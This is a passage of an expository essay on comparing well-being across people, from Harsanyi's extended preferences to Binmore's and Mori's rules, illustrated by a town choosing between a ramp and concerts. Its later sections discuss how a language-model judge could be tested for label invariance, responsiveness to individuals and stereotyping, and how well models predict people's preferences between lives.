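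The last option is to require that rational preferences match the facts about well-being exactly. All rational people then agree, as Harsanyi wanted, so at least one of Olga and Neil must be irrational. But what Neil would prefer if he were rational now depends partly on other people, since he has to agree with them, and agreeing may require him to abandon his deepest values. The explanation is also circular. One life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and they count as rational partly because they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people partly as those who believe the truths of mathematics.

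### The replies that remain

Greaves and Lederman leave two approaches open to anyone who wants to explain well-being by what people want. The "structuralist" approach derives a common scale from each person's own ranking, for example by counting places. In the earlier vote, Ana ranked the options ramp, playground, concerts, and Ben ranked them concerts, ramp, playground. Moving from the concerts to the ramp takes Ana up two places and Ben down one, so her gain would be twice his loss. If the town drops the playground, each moves one place, so her gain would equal his loss. A longer list would make the count less erratic, but someone would still have to decide how finely to divide it. The method also treats everyone who gets their first choice as equally well off, even if one of them hardly cares about any of the options.

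On the "primitivist" view, the strength of a desire is a basic fact that we can compare across people. For example, we say that one child wants another scoop of ice cream more than her brother does. Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, also thinks the solution is to separate desires from preferences. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, tries to explain what makes desires comparable. In his account, facts about what a person desires depend partly on how good or bad things feel to her.

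This seems the more promising reply, because it uses the kind of evidence people ordinarily use to compare stakes. But it no longer relies on anyone's preference between being Ana and being Ben. Instead, the observer has to find out how strongly each of them wants or feels something. Sen's worry about adaptation also applies, since ten years indoors may have weakened Ana's desire to go out as well as changed her choices.

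### Deferring without becoming

Whichever reply works best, an observer can still respect Ana's ranking of her own options. Greaves and Lederman describe two diners, Quinn and Petra. Quinn can fully accept that Petra's tastes should decide what she orders, and also think that if he were Petra, with her tastes, he would rather eat the fish than the meat she likes. The acceptance principle can therefore hold as a rule for the observer's verdicts, even if it is false as a description of what he would prefer. To follow the rule, he has to find out what Petra wants, which can be difficult, but he doesn't have to share her preference.

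That requires much less than comparing her gains with someone else's. It was enough to settle the grant when Ana's only neighbour was Fay, because both wanted the ramp. With Ben in Fay's place, an observer can respect both residents' rankings and still choose either option. To say that the ramp matters more to Ana than the concerts do to Ben, the observer needs another basis, such as the strength of their feelings, their needs, or a view about what matters in a life.

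The comparison can be approximate. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) models such comparisons with a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. An observer could treat gains in a similar way. Suppose he is confident only that a ramp matters to a wheelchair user between half and twice as much as the concerts matter to Ben. He can't tell whether Ana's gain is larger than Ben's loss. But if three wheelchair users would gain and only Ben would lose, their combined gain is at least one and a half times Ben's loss.

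## Whose comparisons count when observers disagree?

An observer who is unsure how Ana's gain compares with Ben's loss can leave some choices undecided. The town has a different problem if it consults two observers who are confident but disagree.

Suppose its advisers are a physiotherapist and a music teacher. Both have talked to Ana and Ben at length and follow the acceptance principle. In the units of the original table, the ramp is worth 20 to Ana and the concerts are worth 30 to Ben. The music teacher weights Ana's units and Ben's equally, so for him the concerts win by 30 to 20. The physiotherapist gives each of Ana's units four times the weight of one of Ben's, so for her the ramp wins by 80 to 30.

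The advisers can differ because the acceptance principle does not fix the exchange rate between Ana's scale and Ben's. Here the choice changes at a rate of 1.5 to 1. More facts might bring the advisers closer, but Olga and Neil had the same facts and still disagreed.

The physiotherapist's 4 to 1 is also ambiguous. She may think the ramp would improve Ana's life far more than the table indicates, or she may accept the table and think Ana's gains deserve priority.

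### Dictatorship in a new form

Economists first studied this problem for observers who only rank positions. Suppose the residents themselves are the observers. Ana would fill in the table as before, while Ben thinks that Ana is doing better than she says and that he is doing worse:

| | Ana's figures | Ben's figures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ramp, Ana) | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| (concerts, Ana) | 30 | 70 | 50 |
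| (ramp, Ben) | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| (concerts, Ben) | 100 | 80 | 90 |

Leximin selects the ramp if the town uses Ana's ranking, because her life with the concerts is at the bottom. If it uses Ben's ranking, leximin selects the concerts, because his life with the ramp is at the bottom.

In 1980 the economist Kevin Roberts proved that a society which tries to combine such rankings runs into a version of Arrow's theorem. Kamaga (2007), in *Non-dictatorial extensive social choice*, gives a precise statement. There are at least two people and at least three social states. Each person ranks all the positions, and a rule turns these rankings into a complete and transitive ranking of the states. The rule must meet three conditions:

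- *Unrestricted domain.* It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- *Binary independence.* Society's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person compares positions in x with positions in y.
- *Weak Pareto.* If every person i ranks (x, i) above (y, i), society ranks x above y.

Any such rule has a dictator, meaning a person d such that, for every combination of rankings and any states x and y, society ranks x above y whenever d ranks (x, d) above (y, d).

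This is surprising because the rule, unlike Arrow's, can take account of what everyone thinks about everyone else's life, yet one person's preferences about his own life still override everything else. Kamaga shows that the result is even stronger under strong Pareto, which also requires society to be indifferent when everyone is indifferent for themselves. What people think about each other's lives then has no effect at all. The only possible rules put people in a fixed order, in which the first person's preference about his own life decides, the second person's breaks ties, and so on.

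Suppose, for example, that the town could put the ramp at the side door instead of the front, and each resident finds the two ramps equally good for himself or herself. Strong Pareto then requires society to be indifferent between them. Now suppose Ana believes that the side ramp would make Ben miserable, although he says he doesn't mind where it goes. Society must still rank the side ramp against the concerts as it ranks the front ramp against them, so Ana's opinion about Ben can't affect the ranking. By repeating this substitution, we can remove the influence of all the opinions that people hold about one another.

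The argument depends on Ana overruling Ben about his own life, which the acceptance principle forbids. Kamaga (2006), in *Extensive social choice and the problem of paternalism*, notes that Sen, Roberts and Suzumura had excluded overruling of this kind by assuming that everyone obeys the identity axiom. With that restriction, a town could apply leximin to Ana's ranking every time and satisfy the other conditions. It would have no dictator in Roberts's sense, since leximin follows Ben's preference whenever Ana ranks his position lowest. But Ana would decide every comparison between the two, and Ben could fairly object.

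Another solution is to use the figures as well as the rankings. The economists Ooghe and Lauwers showed that rules without a dictator exist if the figures carry enough information, or if society may leave some states unranked. One rule in Kamaga's paper averages everyone's figures for each position and then compares the options by their worst-off position. In the table, the lowest average is 60 with the ramp and 50 with the concerts, so the ramp wins. But averaging makes sense only if ten points mean the same in Ana's column as in Ben's, so the town would have to compare the observers' scales before using their figures to compare residents' lives.

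### When every observer has a veto

Some philosophers want to combine observers' rankings of positions into a single ranking only to determine who is better off, and then use a theory of justice to decide what should follow. Adler accepts that observers will differ, and has proposed counting one position as at least as good as another only when every observer ranks it at least as high.

Greaves and Lederman object that requiring all rational observers to agree leaves almost nothing comparable, since a single dissenter could stop us from saying even that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave.

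They then prove that the fault is hard to avoid. Suppose a rule follows every unanimous preference and treats observers alike. (It may give Ana extra say over her own positions, provided that Ben has the same say over his.) Suppose also that its strict comparisons are transitive, and that its verdict on two positions depends only on how observers rank those two. If observers' rankings can vary freely enough, every observer then has a veto, meaning that the rule can't place x above y when even one observer prefers y to x. The proof doesn't require the combined ranking to be complete. Having observers rank lotteries as well doesn't help, because each observer's utility numbers still have their own zero and unit.

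Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up the condition that only the two positions matter. A rule could then count places, as in the Borda method of voting, where each observer gives four points to the best of four positions, three to the next, and so on. With Ana's and Ben's rankings, (concerts, Ben) gets 7 points, (ramp, Ana) gets 6, (ramp, Ben) gets 4 and (concerts, Ana) gets 3. This breaks the deadlock, but it is awkward for defenders of extended preferences. If counting places is a legitimate way to compare people, the structuralist approach already does it without asking anyone to imagine being somebody else.

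### Binmore's learned standard

The impossibility theorems take observers' disagreements as given. Binmore asks where observers' comparisons come from, and thinks that people who live together will come to share them. He developed this theory in the two volumes of *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998) and in *Natural Justice* (2005).

Binmore sees fairness as a tool for avoiding quarrels. People constantly have to settle who speaks next, who gives way in a corridor and how much of a popular dish each guest may take. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) argues that they do this by unconsciously using something like Rawls's original position, and that they need empathetic preferences to do so. Following Harsanyi, he summarises these preferences as the rate at which one person's units of utility trade against another's, and he expresses that rate by giving each person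 a *social index*.

Sympathetic preferences come from the family. A rule from the biologist William Hamilton implies that an animal should value a full cousin's reproductive success at one eighth of its own. A man with such a preference will go hungry if his cousin gains more than eight times what he himself loses. A person can hold an empathetic preference without giving anything up. Binmore suggests that people learned to judge between strangers by treating them as honorary relatives, and then picked up the appropriate indices by imitating people they admired.

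Imitation also explains why the indices might stabilize. In his books, Binmore asks each party in the original position to suppose that he could deceive the others about his empathetic preferences. The parties are in an *empathy equilibrium* if none of them would gain from doing so, judging by the empathetic preferences he really holds. Outside equilibrium, somebody does better by professing a different standard, others copy him, and the standard changes. Binmore expects this process to lead the members of a society to a common standard, though different societies may have different ones.

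A common standard would end the dispute between the town's advisers, but would it be a good one? Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, describes how it forms. When no outside authority enforces agreements, he argues, a fair division satisfies

Ana's gain / Ana's index = Ben's gain / Ben's index,

where each gain is measured from what that person would have without an agreement. Over time, the indices shift until the fair division matches the *Nash bargaining solution*, which is what two rational people would agree on if they simply bargained face to face. It is the division that makes the product of their gains as large as possible.

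Suppose Ana and Ben share a hall that is open for 100 hours a month. Each values every hour equally, and neither can use the hall until they agree. The hall has steps, so for every hour Ana uses it, staff need an extra hour to set up a temporary ramp. Each hour she uses therefore leaves Ben with two fewer. The product of their gains is largest when Ana has 25 hours and Ben has 50. On Binmore's account, people who live with this arrangement for long enough will come to think it fair, with an index of 1 for Ana and 2 for Ben.

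Then the town builds a permanent ramp, and Ana's hours no longer cost more than Ben's. Face-to-face bargaining would now give each of them 50 hours, but the old indices give Ana about 33 and Ben about 67. Binmore would expect the indices to drift towards equality if the new conditions last. Until they do, everyone may sincerely agree that Ben should have twice as many hours as Ana, because the indices still reflect steps that no longer matter.

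The same could happen with advantages that depended on force, wealth or law. Binmore accepts that people's standards of comparison will "necessarily reflect the underlying power structure of a society", and he mentions the poor relation at an eighteenth-century table who dared not take a generous helping. He is trying to explain how fairness works, and he thinks reformers get nowhere by telling people to use comparisons that seem unfair to them. That may be good advice for reformers, but if power shapes the comparisons, even complete agreement in the town about the exchange rate would not show that anyone had understood what the ramp would do for Ana.

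The economist Robert Sugden, who commented on Binmore's lecture, doubted that everyday rules involve such comparisons. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, the one who arrived first goes first. Drivers follow this convention because they expect others to, and they resent people who break it. They do so without imagining a bargain behind a veil of ignorance. Binmore replied that fairness norms are a special case and that Rawls and Harsanyi had found something real about how they work. If Sugden is right about even some of these rules, those rules reveal less about how people compare one another's gains than Binmore supposes.

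### Mori's average of everyone's weights

Mori also starts from the comparisons people already make, such as when they choose between charities or vote for a tax they will have to pay, but he does not need those comparisons to converge. He requires society to defer to a person when only that person's outcome is at stake. This requirement, which he calls *individual sovereignty*, also covers risks. A government that makes a passenger wear a seatbelt against his will violates it, even if he and the government agree that injuries are bad, because it imposes more caution on him than he would choose.

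Sovereignty is narrower than Karni and Weymark's principle of acceptance. Their observer defers to all of a person's preferences about society, including preferences about what other people get, while Mori's society defers to each person only about his or her own outcome. Mori proves that society must then add up people's utilities from their own outcomes, with a positive weight on each. What people want for one another can affect only the weights. If a rich man votes for higher taxes on himself, society still counts the tax as a loss to him.

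Mori then sets the weights by the geometric mean, as in the town of three. Suppose Ana weighs her own utility against Ben's at 4 to 1, and Ben weighs the two equally. The town's ratio is then

√(4 × 1) = 2,

so Ana's 20 counts as 40 against Ben's 30, and the ramp wins.

An ordinary average would give inconsistent answers. The average of 4 and 1 is 2.5, so Ana would count 2.5 times as much as Ben. But if we start with Ben's weight relative to Ana's, the ratios are 1/4 and 1. Their average is 5/8, so Ana would count only 1.6 times as much. The geometric mean gives 2 to 1 either way. The scale of anyone's utility doesn't matter either. If we multiply Ana's numbers by ten, everyone's weight on them falls to a tenth, and so does the town's weight.

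Mori derives the geometric mean from three conditions. If everyone has the same preferences, society must share them. It must not matter who holds which preferences. And when a choice affects only some people, society must ignore everyone's preferences about the others. The proof requires at least three people because it uses the requirement that Ana's weight relative to Ben's, multiplied by Ben's relative to Cleo's, must equal Ana's relative to Cleo's. With only two people, the geometric mean is one of several formulas that meet the conditions.

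The mutual concern that Mori assumes is even more demanding when outcomes are uncertain, because everyone must also accept the risks each person would take with their own outcome. People also must not care how their own outcomes are correlated with other people's. In the basic theory, any outcome for one person can go with any outcome for another, but with the grant, Ana can't have the ramp while Ben has the concerts. The town never faces a choice that affects only one of them, so sovereignty applies only if people can rank such imaginary combinations. Mori extends the theory to limited sets of options, but he finds that sovereignty may then require much less.

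His rule can also reject a plan that everyone supports. Suppose a plan would leave Ana 20 worse off and Ben and Cleo 19 better off each. Ana weighs all three of them equally. Ben and Cleo each give themselves and Ana a weight of 1, and give each other 1/8. Ana is in favour, since −20 + 19 + 19 = 18. Ben and Cleo are each narrowly in favour, since −20 + 19 + 19/8 is about 1.4. But the rule gives Ana a social weight of 1 and the others 1/2 each (the cube root of 1/8), so the plan's total is −20 + 9.5 + 9.5 = −1 and it is rejected. One could defend this as a refusal to take advantage of Ana's generosity, but it is still odd to reject a plan that all three people want.

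Using this rule to settle disputes about how well off people are raises a further difficulty. In Binmore's terms, Mori's weights come from sympathetic preferences, since they show how much people care about one another's outcomes. Ana's 4 to 1 may reflect a considered judgment about life without a ramp, or it may only show that she puts herself first. If Ben also favoured himself by 4 to 1, the two ratios would cancel out and the concerts would win by 30 to 20. The ramp won earlier only because Ben was less partial to himself.

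The rule treats contempt in the same way. Mori acknowledges that society would inherit people's prejudices about race, gender or class, and that someone with many friends could count for more than someone with few. Suppose a neighbour joins Ana and Ben and gives Ana's utility a hundredth of the weight he gives Ben's. The cube root of 4 × 1 × 0.01 is about 0.34, so Ana's 20 now counts as about 7, and the rule clearly favours the concerts. Mori takes this as a reason for courts and constitutions that do not simply add up what people want. But a court that set the neighbour's ratio aside would have to decide which ratios to keep, which would require its own view of how much Ana's gains should count.

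## What would an AI judge have to do to meet this standard?

Suppose the town asks a language model instead of a court. The prompt describes Ana, Ben and the two options, and the model answers that the ramp is fairer. It may have worked out that Ana would be the worst off without the ramp, or weighted her gains at 4 to 1, as the physiotherapist did. Or it may have repeated a sentiment about accessibility that is common in its training text. Neuman (2026) notes in *Justice After Identity* that models can recommend redistribution in similar words for very different reasons. The town therefore needs to know how the model reached its verdict.

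### Three steps

The theory divides the work into three steps, which the town could ask the model to report one at a time:

1. *Value each position.* The judge ranks each person's options as that person would, and estimates how far apart they are.
2. *Put the values on a common scale.* The judge compares Ana's gains with Ben's and gives its basis for doing so, such as the strength of their desires or the urgency of their needs. It may give a range.
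3. *Apply a stated rule.* The judge names a rule, such as the highest average or leximin, and derives the verdict from the values.

Ana can check her own ranking, and anyone can check the last step by redoing the sum. With the numbers in the original table, a judge that claims to average must choose the concerts. Nobody can check the common scale against a correct answer, because well-informed advisers can disagree about it. The town can at most ask the judge to state its exchange rate, give reasons for it and use the same rate in similar cases.

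The town also has to decide whether Ana's hopes for Ben belong in her valuation. Karni and Weymark's principle would include them, while Mori's individual sovereignty would leave them out.

Suppes's reason for working in steps was that single shares can be easier to rank than whole outcomes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest another. They think a model that must notice a relevant difference between groups and decide what follows from it in a single answer tends to fall back on the easier rule of treating everyone alike. They therefore have the model first say whether the situation calls for different treatment, and then decide. This gave the best scores in 28 of their 40 comparisons, but supplying the correct answer to the first question did not always improve the decision. A model can be given the right values and not use them, so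 the town should test each step and whether the verdict follows from the steps.

### Two requirements on identity

Let v(x; d, ℓ) be the value the judge gives to option x in the position of a person with needs, tastes and abilities d and label ℓ. The label covers the person's name and any group membership that makes no difference to d.

*Responsiveness to persons* requires that v(x; d, ℓ) be at least as high as v(y; d, ℓ) exactly when a person with those needs, tastes and abilities finds x at least as good as y. This is Sen's identity axiom applied to a model. *Label invariance* requires that v(x; d, ℓ) = v(x; d, ℓ′) for any two labels ℓ and ℓ′. It also requires that the verdict stay the same when only the labels, the order of presentation or the narrator change.

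We can test both on the grant. To test label invariance, swap the names, so that Ben uses the wheelchair and Ana loves music. To test responsiveness, put the names back and remove the wheelchair. Suppose that Ana would then have no use for a ramp and would mildly enjoy the concerts. A good judge's values would be:

| | Original | Names swapped | Wheelchair removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: ramp, concerts | 50, 30 | 70, 100 | 70, 75 |
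| Ben: ramp, concerts | 70, 100 | 50, 30 | 70, 100 |
| Highest average | Concerts | Concerts | Concerts |
| Leximin | Ramp | Ramp | Concerts |

If the names are swapped, the values the judge assigns should stay with the person who uses the wheelchair. If the wheelchair is removed from the description, the preference the judge attributes to Ana should reverse. A judge that averages chooses the concerts in all three cases, so testing whether it responds to the wheelchair requires examining the values as well as the verdicts.

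A judge could still pass by stereotype if it assumed that every wheelchair user wants the ramp. So the test should include another version in which Ana still uses a wheelchair but sings in a choir, rarely goes to the library and says she would rather have the concerts. The judge should then rank the concerts higher for her.

Either requirement is easy to meet if we ignore the other. A judge that gives everyone the same values is invariant to labels, and one that reacts to every detail will react to the wheelchair. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) deals with a similar problem at the level of groups. Half of its questions call for treating two groups differently, and half for treating them alike. *Difference awareness* is the share of the first half that a model answers correctly. *Contextual awareness* is the number of those correct answers divided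 by the sum of that number and the number of answers in the second half that single out a group.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions of each kind. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero for difference awareness and has no score for contextual awareness, because that would mean dividing zero by zero. A model that always singles out a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 for difference awareness but only 1,000/2,000 = 0.5 for contextual awareness. Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks reviewed, 32 were built on the assumption that a fair model ignores group differences. A judge tuned to such tests could do very well on them and still have no information about Ana.

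The benchmark's questions also show that the same word can be just a label in one case and describe a person's needs in another. A shop that bans headwear may reject an applicant for wearing a baseball cap, but American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, so the shop may have to allow a hijab. The applicant's religion would be irrelevant to whether she could work a till. The benchmark's designers had to choose the correct answers to questions about values, and other people may dispute their choices. The correct answers in a test of responsiveness to persons are less controversial, since Ana can say which option she prefers.

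### Four designs

The town could present the case to the model in at least four ways:

| Design | What happens |
|---|---|
| Identities removed | The model reads about "Resident 1" and "Resident 2" |
| Full profiles | The model reads about Ana's and Ben's ages, jobs, health and tastes, and judges between them |
| Speaking as each person | The model answers as Ana, then as Ben |
| Collected valuations | Ana and Ben value the options themselves, and the model works from their answers |

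Removing identities secures label invariance, because a judge cannot favour a name it isn't given. Instructing the model to ignore the name is a poor substitute. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that such instructions moved two models' answers further from the ones they gave when they did not know a person's race or gender. To fix this, they let the model send a redacted description to a fresh copy of itself and read the copy's answer.

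Deciding what to redact is difficult. If someone removes Ana's disability as a protected characteristic, the model has no information showing that a ramp matters more to Resident 1 than to anyone else. It may assume a typical resident who values the ramp at 70 and the concerts at 100. It would then judge as the music lover did when he imagined himself in both places, and the concerts would win under every rule. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that when a system has to interpret social situations, paying too little attention to identity "becomes a substantive stance". A careful redactor would delete "Ana" and "disabled" but keep "cannot climb steps". That works well in this case, but it requires someone to know in advance which facts matter.

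Full profiles supply those facts, but they also include details such as Ana's age, sex and disability, which the model may use to work out what people like her usually want and give that answer for her. Suppose a ramp is worth 40 to five wheelchair users and nothing to another five, who have other ways in. A judge that estimates 20 for all ten gets the group's average right but is wrong about every member. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) warns that a good match with a group's average can hide this kind of failure, and reports that demographic profiles improved the match for most models by pulling individual answers towards the average. Models can also exaggerate what a category reveals. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 10 percent of the real variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but at least 60 percent of the variation in models' imitations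 of them. A profile helps if it describes what Ana does all day and what she has said she wants, whereas a list of her demographic categories mostly leads the model to guess.

The design in which the model speaks as each person comes closest to what Harsanyi had in mind. It also resembles the philosopher Susan Moller Okin's 1989 reading of Rawls. She thought anyone using the original position must think from the perspective of everybody, "in the sense of each in turn". Jaggar (2015), in *On Susan Moller Okin’s “Reason and Feeling in Thinking about Justice”*, replies that this demands so much of a philosopher that we may doubt whether anyone can use the method. A model can at least write a thousand first-person statements in an afternoon.

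But a model speaking as a member of a group may be repeating what outsiders say about that group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, point out that writers rarely mention their own demographic identity, so much of the text that names a group comes from people outside it. Training also rewards the likelier continuation, which works against the variety within a group. When one model spoke as a person with impaired vision, its opinion on immigration began with regret that it could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border", which is how a sighted person might imagine a blind one. People have made the same mistake. Researchers have blindfolded sighted people to simulate blindness, and relatives of autistic people have often pressed for medical treatment when autistic people themselves wanted accommodation and less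 stigma.

Giving a model a role can also make it ignore the values it is supposed to express. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had small open models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. The models almost never settled on the polluting outcome in these roles, even when a table of payoffs made it the best choice for each of them. A model speaking as Ben might give up his concerts because a likeable character would, even though the prompt includes how much they mean to him. In Binmore's terms, it would be reporting a sympathetic preference when the judge needs to know what the concerts are worth to Ben.

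Even perfect impersonation would complete only the first step. Suppose the model rates the ramp 9 out of 10 when answering as Ana and the concerts 8 out of 10 when answering as Ben. Each rating is on that person's own scale. Using the same program for both does not make the ratings comparable, just as Harsanyi's function V did not give comparable values even though it was the same for everyone.

Asking Ana and Ben for their own valuations avoids the need to impersonate them. They can rank the options, say what they would give up and explain why. Somebody still has to question them and put their answers on a common scale, because Ben may exaggerate, Ana may have learned to expect little, and the two may use a ten-point scale differently. A fresh copy of the model can then apply the rule to the four resulting numbers without knowing which are Ana's. The town can therefore combine designs, using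 everything Ana and Ben say to value their positions and hiding who they are when it applies the rule.

### The view from everywhere

Rawls's critics doubted that people could forget who they are, or that they should discard what their lives had taught them. A language model has no class, race, gender or biography of its own, but its training text contains the views of many kinds of people. Neuman suggests that it might approximate Rawls's original position by including all those identities instead of excluding them, which he calls the "view from everywhere".

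He proposes to test the idea by varying what the model is told about its own position. In the *default* condition, the prompt gives it no identity. In *situated* conditions, the prompt assigns it one, such as rich or poor, employer or worker. In the *veiled* condition, the model will occupy one of the positions but isn't told which. An impartial model's choice should change little from one assigned identity to another.

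Other versions of the veil give the model a probability of being each type of resident, either equal for every type or weighted by population. In a town of three wheelchair users and one music lover, equal chances for each type favour the concerts by 65 to 60, while weighting by population favours the ramp by 55 to 47.5. An equal chance of being each person gives the same result as weighting by population, so the prompt has to specify whether "equal chance" applies to types or to people. A model that gives priority to the worst off would choose the ramp whatever the chances.

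Another of Neuman's tests uses invented groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves. The prompt gives each group's size, income, health, opportunities and exposure to risk. The researcher then replaces the invented names with familiar ones and leaves the conditions unchanged. If the model's decision changes, it is reacting to associations with the names. Neuman would also reverse familiar status relations, so that a historically dominant group is the poorest, and see whether the model protects the group that is worst off in the prompt.

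These are good tests of label invariance, and they show something about the rule a model applies. They are much less informative about responsiveness, because an Orin has an income and a state of health but no tastes. A researcher could add tastes, for instance by describing an Orin who would take a pay cut to live on a quieter street. The reversal test may not show whether a model that favours a formerly oppressed group is repeating a learned sympathy or making a judgment Neuman would accept, because he also wants the model to take account of historical barriers where they affect fair opportunity.

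The abstract of Neuman's paper announces a comparison of human judgments with those of models before and after fine-tuning (the later training that shapes how a model answers), but the version he posted in October 2026 reports no results. The view from everywhere is therefore still a hypothesis. Neuman cautions that affluent and well-connected people produce more of the text that survives, and that much of what models learn about marginalised groups comes from outsiders. A developer can add missing voices, but then has to decide how much each should count. The town's advisers disagreed on this question, and Neuman says it has no neutral answer.

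### The right to be an exception

A judge that learns from patterns will sometimes meet a person who doesn't fit them. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that people have a right not to be presumed to fit. Before applying a rule drawn from data, they say, a decision-maker must take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and must take more care when the decision could do more harm. Their legal model is *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a sentence that grave requires the court to consider the individual offender.

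The right differs from a right to a correct decision. A man denied bail can never prove that he would have turned up for trial, but he can complain that the judge considered only how people like him behave. Similarly, if the model infers that Ana wants the ramp from the fact that most wheelchair users do, it may well be correct, but it has not considered whether she is the Ana who sings in the choir.

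More detail helps only up to a point. Few wheelchair users are 34, sing and live above a bakery, so a judge that looks for people just like Ana will find little evidence. Some uncertainty would remain anyway, because nobody knows whom she would meet if she could get into the library. Cen and Raghavan conclude that when a decision could do serious harm, the judge should act only if it is sufficiently certain.

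Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney (2024), in *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception*, doubt that a language model can honour this right fully, however accurate it becomes. They distinguish three ways of understanding someone: comparing her with similar people, applying a general theory of how minds work, and empathy, which involves sharing some of what she feels and imagining her situation as hers while remaining oneself. They hold that language models can use only the first. To show that accuracy isn't enough, they imagine a lender who decides on loans by picking 0 or 1 at random. He may happen to make the right decision about an applicant with unusual circumstances, but he hasn't considered those circumstances.

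The example is persuasive, but it seems to count in the model's favour. Details about Ana can affect a model's answer, and the choir version of the test shows whether they do. Kidder and colleagues tried something similar when they asked GPT-4 about a job applicant who had a gap in his employment record because he had been caring for a dying parent. The model leaned towards reconsidering him. They concede that models may come to surpass people at predicting behaviour and attributing mental states, and that human empathy is unreliable and tends to favour people like ourselves. Their remaining argument is that making the effort to take up someone's point of view is a form of respect that accuracy cannot replace. Ana might reasonably want that effort from the people who govern her town. But the judge can value the ramp without it, because respecting her ranking requires finding out what she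 prefers rather than feeling as she does.

### Standards for the role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against building AI systems to satisfy people's combined preferences, including by Harsanyi's weighted sum. People form their preferences from values, habits and social pressure, so a stated preference is only evidence of what someone cares about. They propose instead that each AI system follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards.

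In the grant case, the residents might agree that whoever allocates public money must hear each applicant, publish reasons and put access to public buildings before entertainment. Ana would then get her ramp without anyone having to compare her gain with Ben's loss. The residents might well agree on these rules even if they could never agree on an exchange rate between one person's gains and another's losses.

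Ben would want to know how they chose the priority for access. If they bargained for it, the result may reflect who could hold out longest, as Binmore's standards do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a standard may need a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. But whether Ben's rejection is reasonable depends partly on what he would lose and what Ana would otherwise suffer, so deciding that still requires at least a rough comparison of the two. When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest relying on what they would agree to, or letting each party run its own system when that does others little harm. But a model can't predict what Ana and Ben would agree to without knowing what each of them wants, and separate systems won't help when there is only one grant.

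Their proposal therefore replaces less of the specification than it seems to. It gives the residents a way to choose the rule in the third step, and it can settle some cases before any comparison. They would also sometimes give more weight to the people a decision affects most, partly because those people tend to know more about the harm.

### Asking the people themselves

Neuman firmly rejects using a model in place of the people it describes. He argues that a government obliged to consult a community cannot do so by asking a model what the community would say, a practice he calls "technocratic ventriloquism". He would let models compare perspectives and identify neglected objections, provided that the people concerned can correct how the model represents them and challenge the weight it gives them. Okin moved in a similar direction. According to Jaggar, she increasingly emphasized actual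 rather than imagined discussion in her later work, and quietly dropped the original position.

This argument would hold even if a model could predict Ana's answer perfectly, because a prediction doesn't let her do what she could do in a real consultation. She might reject the choice on offer and ask why the concerts can't move to a hall without steps. She could also hear Ben out and change her mind, or vote against the councillors who ignored her.

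A town can easily ask two residents, but a health service cannot question millions of patients about every treatment it might fund. Some of the people its decisions will affect are infants or not yet born. In such cases somebody has to estimate what a life is worth to the person living it, and if a model doesn't do it, an official usually does.

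## How well do models judge what a life is worth to the person living it?

An official who has to value a treatment for patients he can't question usually starts from what most people seem to want. Language models learn from text that is full of evidence about what people want, including novels, obituaries and complaints about work. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can use this evidence to choose between whole lives as people do. They showed pairs of life stories to a broad sample of Americans and to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

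### Choosing between two lives

The researchers started from 28 template stories, half about women and half about men. Each is three to five paragraphs long and covers a person's work, family, friendships, pastimes and death. In a sample story they published, Mia tours with her brothers' folk band, spends much of her earnings on cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

They then varied five details at random:

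- the age at death, from 60 to 90;
- the household income, from two thirds to four thirds of a typical figure for the occupation;
- the year of death, from 2000 to 2019, which also determined the year of birth;
- whether the story mentioned hardship at work;
- whether it mentioned good health before the final illness.

The random variation separates the effect of one change, such as five more years of life, from the effect of everything else in a story. The two people in a pair were always the same sex, and their typical incomes differed by no more than a factor of five.

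The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the US adult population. GPT-5.4 received the same pairs and was told to answer as an adult American. In one version it replied at once with a single letter, and in another it reasoned first. Nobody had published the survey's results, so the model can't have learned them from its training text.

This is how often various predictors matched the choice that a respondent made:

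| Predictor | Choices matched |
|---|---|
| Another respondent's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering at once | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 68% |
| The life that most people really prefer (estimate) | 71% |
| The same respondent's choice four weeks later | 74% |
| The life that the respondent really prefers (estimate) | 85% |

GPT-5.4 therefore predicts a stranger's choice better than another stranger's choice does. This is less impressive than it sounds, because people often change their minds, which makes one person's choice a poor predictor of another's.

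To allow for this, Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that a respondent picks at random with probability r and otherwise follows a settled preference. Her two answers to the same pair then have a correlation of (1 − r)². The observed correlation was 0.49, so r is about 0.30. Different people's answers had a correlation of only 0.22, which is too low for random picking alone to explain. The researchers estimate that, in an average pair, 20 percent of people really prefer the less popular life.

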